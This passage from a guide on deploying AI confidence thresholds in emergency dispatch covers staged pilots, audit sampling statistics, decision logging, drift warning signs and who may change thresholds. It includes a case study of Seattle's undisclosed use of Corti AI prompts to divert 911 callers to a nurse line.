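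The threshold calculation has to include the time a responder needs to catch up on the call. If the caller has spoken for two minutes at 150 words a minute, the transcript is 300 words long, and reading it at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds. A 40-word summary takes ten seconds, so reading the transcript instead adds about a minute to the time the patient has already spent in the queue.

The mix of deferred cases can also affect judgement. A gate that defers mainly one kind of case sends people long runs of similar cases. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested this with 226 participants, who made 33,900 judgements, and concludes that such a skewed mix can change people's accuracy. A dispatcher who has just confirmed eight strokes in a row might hesitate over the ninth, much as students start to doubt themselves and change right answers when the correct option on a multiple-choice test keeps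 appearing in the same position.

A service could break up these runs by giving dispatchers some ordinary calls that the system would otherwise handle alone. This would also keep them in practice at judging routine calls, which they would have to do if the software failed. In the earlier example's normal hour, staff had time for 30 reviews and the gate deferred 24 cases, so they could take up to six ordinary calls, though the deferred cases would wait longer. In the disaster hour they could take none, so they would have to practise beforehand.

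## Piloting and monitoring the gate

A gate that does well on past calls can still fail in a working control room, where data feeds drop out, callers hang up and tired staff approve whatever is on the screen. A service should therefore give the gate authority in stages, and write down before each stage which results would stop the rollout. If it sets those criteria afterwards, it will be under pressure to continue because it will already have signed a contract, trained staff and launched the system publicly.

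| Stage | What to measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past events | Severe cases missed, and the length of the review queue hour by hour | The miss rate could be above the service's limit, or the queue outgrows the staff |
| Run silently beside staff | Disagreements with staff, missing inputs, share of calls deferred | Errors are clearly more common than in the replay |
| Act alone on one narrow task | Errors found by audit, repeat calls, waits for deferred callers | An automated decision seriously harms someone, or audits find too many errors |
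| Widen, one change at a time | The same measures for each new task, site or shift | The new part exceeds the limits set for the first task |

### From replay to acting alone

A replay should include at least one past disaster, with calls arriving at their real times, so that the service can see how long the review queue would have become. The software should get only the information that was available at each moment. If a dispatcher corrected the address two minutes into a call and the replay uses the corrected version from the start, the test will hide a location error. Outcomes can also mislead because staff decisions affected them. For example, a patient who recovered after a crew treated her may look as if she never needed one.

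During silent running, the software records its decisions on live calls but doesn't act on them. Staff handle every call without seeing the software's answer, so the service gets an independent human decision even on calls the software would have handled alone. The service won't have an independent decision for every call once the gate is live, so it should keep the results of silent running as a baseline. A month is long enough to expose a broken data feed but may not include a storm or many severe cases.

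For the third stage, the New Orleans rule for duplicate crash calls is a good model because it is narrow and easy to audit. The service could let the system handle a random half of the eligible calls and send the rest to staff, as the Copenhagen trial did in showing only half of its alerts. Without that comparison, the service could credit the gate for good results that were due to a quiet month.

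The stopping rule should specify error counts. Suppose the service will accept errors in at most 1% of the calls the system handles alone, and it audits 300 of them. If it finds no errors, it has good evidence that the rate is below 1% and can consider widening the task. If it finds seven or more, it should withdraw the gate, because a system with a 1% error rate would make that many errors only about 3% of the time. One to six errors is inconclusive, so the service should leave the task as it is and audit more calls. If an automated decision seriously harms someone, the service should pause the system immediately, whatever the overall error rate.

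When the service widens the task, it should change one thing at a time. If it adds night shifts and a new type of call in the same week, it won't know which caused a rise in errors. A new version of the model should go back to silent running, since the earlier audits tested different software. The service also needs to keep enough trained staff to take the work back, or it won't be able to withdraw the gate.

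### Errors that nobody sees

Once the gate is live, a person answers every deferred call, but nobody may check the calls the system handles alone. In the example from the first section, the system handled 600 of 1,000 calls and got 12 wrong. If one wrong decision in ten leads to a complaint, the service will hear about roughly one of those errors and may believe the error rate is 0.2% when it is 2%. Loosening the threshold makes the problem worse, because fewer calls reach a person who might notice a mistake.

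The remedy is to audit a random sample of the automated cases. But a small audit can easily miss a real problem. If a share e of automated cases is wrong, the chance that an audit of n cases finds no error is:

(1 − e)^n

| True error rate | 100 cases audited | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

If 1% of cases contain an error, an audit of 100 cases will find no errors more than a third of the time. At that rate, a service that automates 600 calls a day would make about six errors a day, and the audit could still find none.

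One way to run the audit is to send a random 2% of confident calls to dispatchers before the system acts. At 600 confident calls a day, that is 12 extra reviews a day, or 300 in 25 days. Dispatchers shouldn't know which calls these are, or they may treat them as easy. Unlike a review of old recordings, this protects the patients in the sample. It also helps keep staff in practice.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If dispatchers are wrong on 5% of calls and the system on 1%, an audit of 300 calls will include about 15 dispatcher errors and three system errors. A second reviewer therefore has to settle each disagreement, where possible by checking what the crew or hospital found.

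Checking suspicious calls finds errors faster, but the service has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the system handles 10,000 calls alone and 200 of those callers ring back within a day. The service reviews all 200 and finds ten errors, then reviews a random 500 of the other 9,800 and finds one. That one error represents about 20 among the 9,800, so the best estimate is 30 errors in the 10,000 calls, or 0.3%. Dividing 11 errors by 700 reviews would greatly overstate the rate, at 1.6%. The weighted estimate is still rough, because one error in 500 is consistent with anything from almost none to about 110 in the 9,800.

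### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

A service can lose track of mistakes even when a person makes every decision. In June 2026, Beekman reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Seattle's fire department had used AI on live medical calls for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. The software, from the Danish company Corti, listens to every medical 911 call. When it classifies a call as suitable for a nurse, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer to a nurse line in Texas.

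The nurse line opened in 2022, when the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs it. Nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department also changed AMR's contract in 2022 so that ambulances ordered by nurses were exempt from time standards and tracking.

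The department appears to have introduced the AI in stages. It signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check completed calls, Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman. Live prompts began in December 2023, only for the nurse line. But Lombard said the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improved callers' outcomes.

The available figures measure transfers. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the AI with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%, and Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. If dispatchers had previously transferred 100 patients a month, the increase would be the same whether the extra 32 all had minor problems or some needed an ambulance.

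Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He still described the system as validated and said the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The department had a better case for staying at the same stage, because it had no outcome data and had not met one of its aims.

The department says that it has been conservative, that dispatchers have the final authority, and that it doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. Corti also says its software only supports trained dispatchers, who make every decision. The dispatchers' authority is a safeguard, but its strength depends on how often they reject bad prompts, which Beekman's reports don't show. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers chose the same patient as the model much more often when they could see its selection.

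Neither the department nor Corti has publicly said whether the prompts depend on a confidence threshold. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said only that a message can appear because of the caller's words, pace and tone. Software that prompts on some calls and not others needs some cut-off. But in Seattle a dispatcher decides every call, however certain the software is, so a cut-off for showing advice isn't a deferral gate.

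At a city council hearing in September 2026, Scoggins said AMR was responsible for tracking nurse-line calls, because dispatchers had identified them as lower-level emergencies and "they are now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) describes this as an acknowledged gap in oversight. The prompts encourage dispatchers not to send an ambulance straight away. Mistakes in this kind of decision are the hardest to detect, and the city stops tracking the patient as soon as a dispatcher follows a prompt.

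A case from before the AI prompts began shows what can go wrong after a transfer to the nurse line. In 2022, Pamela Hogan, who was 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after she was transferred, despite calling 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate. AMR settled the suit in summer 2026, and EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026) reports that the agreement is confidential. Repeat calls like hers are among the easiest warning signs for a service to collect.

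Other services do track such calls. CONFIRE, a dispatch agency in San Bernardino County, California, counted 751 transfers to its nurses in December 2025. Of these, 181 ended early because the caller hung up, the line disconnected or someone declared an emergency. Counting the declared emergencies separately would be more useful, since those calls are the most likely to have been transferred wrongly.

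The Seattle Fire Department hadn't kept the AI completely secret. Its *2023 annual report* mentioned "an AI component" that routed calls more quickly, and The Urbanist listed a test of Corti on non-emergency calls among the city's AI pilots. Few callers would have learned from either source that software was listening to their emergency medical calls.

The department has been more open about a less risky Corti product. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers an app that transcribes conversations between patients and ambulance crews. The pilot is planned to last at least six months from August 2026. Crews tell patients about the app, patients can refuse it, and crews correct the transcript before a language model extracts medical details from it. The 911 prompts, which can delay an ambulance, hadn't gone through the city's surveillance review when Beekman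 reported on them in June.

In November, The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reported that a city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently acted on almost none of them. The University of Washington is now evaluating the program, though officials gave no details at the September hearing. The chair of the council's public safety committee wants the city to track ambulances ordered by nurses, but AMR would have to agree to change the five-year contract it signed in 2025.

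### What to log for each decision

A service needs to record each decision in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it later. The log for the man at the kitchen table might contain the following.

| Record | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Recording, transcript, location, poor-audio warning | Transcription errors and faulty data |
| Signal | 45% uncertainty, with the model version | Confidence that no longer matches accuracy |
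| Threshold | 10%, normal setting | Unapproved changes |
| Action | Deferred, no ambulance sent | Actions outside the permitted list |
| Responder | Dispatcher's ID, decision and what the screen showed | Over-trust, under-trust or tiredness |
| Delay | 70 seconds on the line, 95 seconds in the queue | Harm from deferring |
| Outcome | Hospital confirmed a stroke | Wrong decisions |

The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in because it arrives days later, often from another organisation. The dispatch centre, nurse line, ambulance crew and hospital therefore need to share a case number. A service that sends callers to a contractor should put this requirement in the contract before the first transfer, while it can still choose another supplier.

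The log should also cover calls where the software did nothing. If Seattle logged only calls with a prompt, for example, it couldn't count the suitable calls the software missed. Recording what the responder saw matters for fairness as well as for finding faults, as in the earlier remote triage example.

### Signs of trouble

A rise in deferrals may mean that the calls have changed or that an input has failed. A centre that takes 120 calls an hour and normally defers 20% will average 24 deferrals an hour. Chance alone will rarely push that above 37, so an hour with 45 needs an explanation. A sudden fall does too, because a fault can make the system more confident, as with the broken water gauge.

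When dispatchers override fewer recommendations, either the software has improved or they have stopped checking it. A random audit of the recommendations can show which. Suppose dispatchers used to override 8% of recommendations and now override 2%. If the audit finds that 6% of recommendations are still wrong, dispatchers are approving at least two-thirds of the errors.

Average waiting times can hide dangerous delays. If 95 of 100 deferred callers wait one minute and the other five wait 30, the average is less than two and a half minutes. A service should therefore track the longest waits, and track them separately for calls that may be life-threatening.

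A service has to audit many calls to find out whether the gate makes more errors for some groups of callers than for others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 6%, it needs to audit about 370 calls from each group. If one group makes 5% of all calls, a simple random audit would have to cover about 7,400 calls to include 370 from that group, so the service should sample extra calls from it. The service may not know callers' accents or disabilities, but it could start by comparing calls with and without an interpreter.

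Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment. If the software can't recognize speech in a particular accent and correctly defers those calls, dispatchers may get them right, but the callers will wait longer than everyone else. The service needs to compare deferral rates and waiting times between groups, as well as error rates.

### Who can change the threshold during an event

The duty supervisor is usually the best person to change the threshold in a dispatch centre, because she can see the queue and knows how many staff and ambulances are available. But she shouldn't have to work out a new threshold during a flood, so the medical director could test a few settings by replay, such as "normal", "surge" and "off", and approve them in advance. For public warnings, the incident commander could choose between settings that the emergency management agency had approved.

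A stricter setting can lengthen the wait for a human responder, so it may not be safer. In the earlier disaster-hour example, raising the share of calls deferred from 40% to 60% would make the queue grow by 150 calls an hour instead of 90. The control screen should therefore show the expected wait before the supervisor confirms the change.

Loosening the threshold needs tighter control because the extra errors may go unnoticed. The supervisor could choose any setting within an approved range but would need the medical director's agreement to go beyond it. Each change should expire after a fixed time, perhaps two hours, unless she renews it, and the log should record her name and reason. Software that adjusts the threshold as the queue changes should stay within the approved range, and the vendor shouldn't be able to change the threshold remotely without the service's consent.

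Any dispatcher who spots a fault, such as a location service that places every caller on the same street, should be able to stop automated actions immediately. EU law will require that people can stop a high-risk system safely. The supervisor should decide whether to restart the system after someone has found the fault's cause and checked the calls the system handled while the fault was present.
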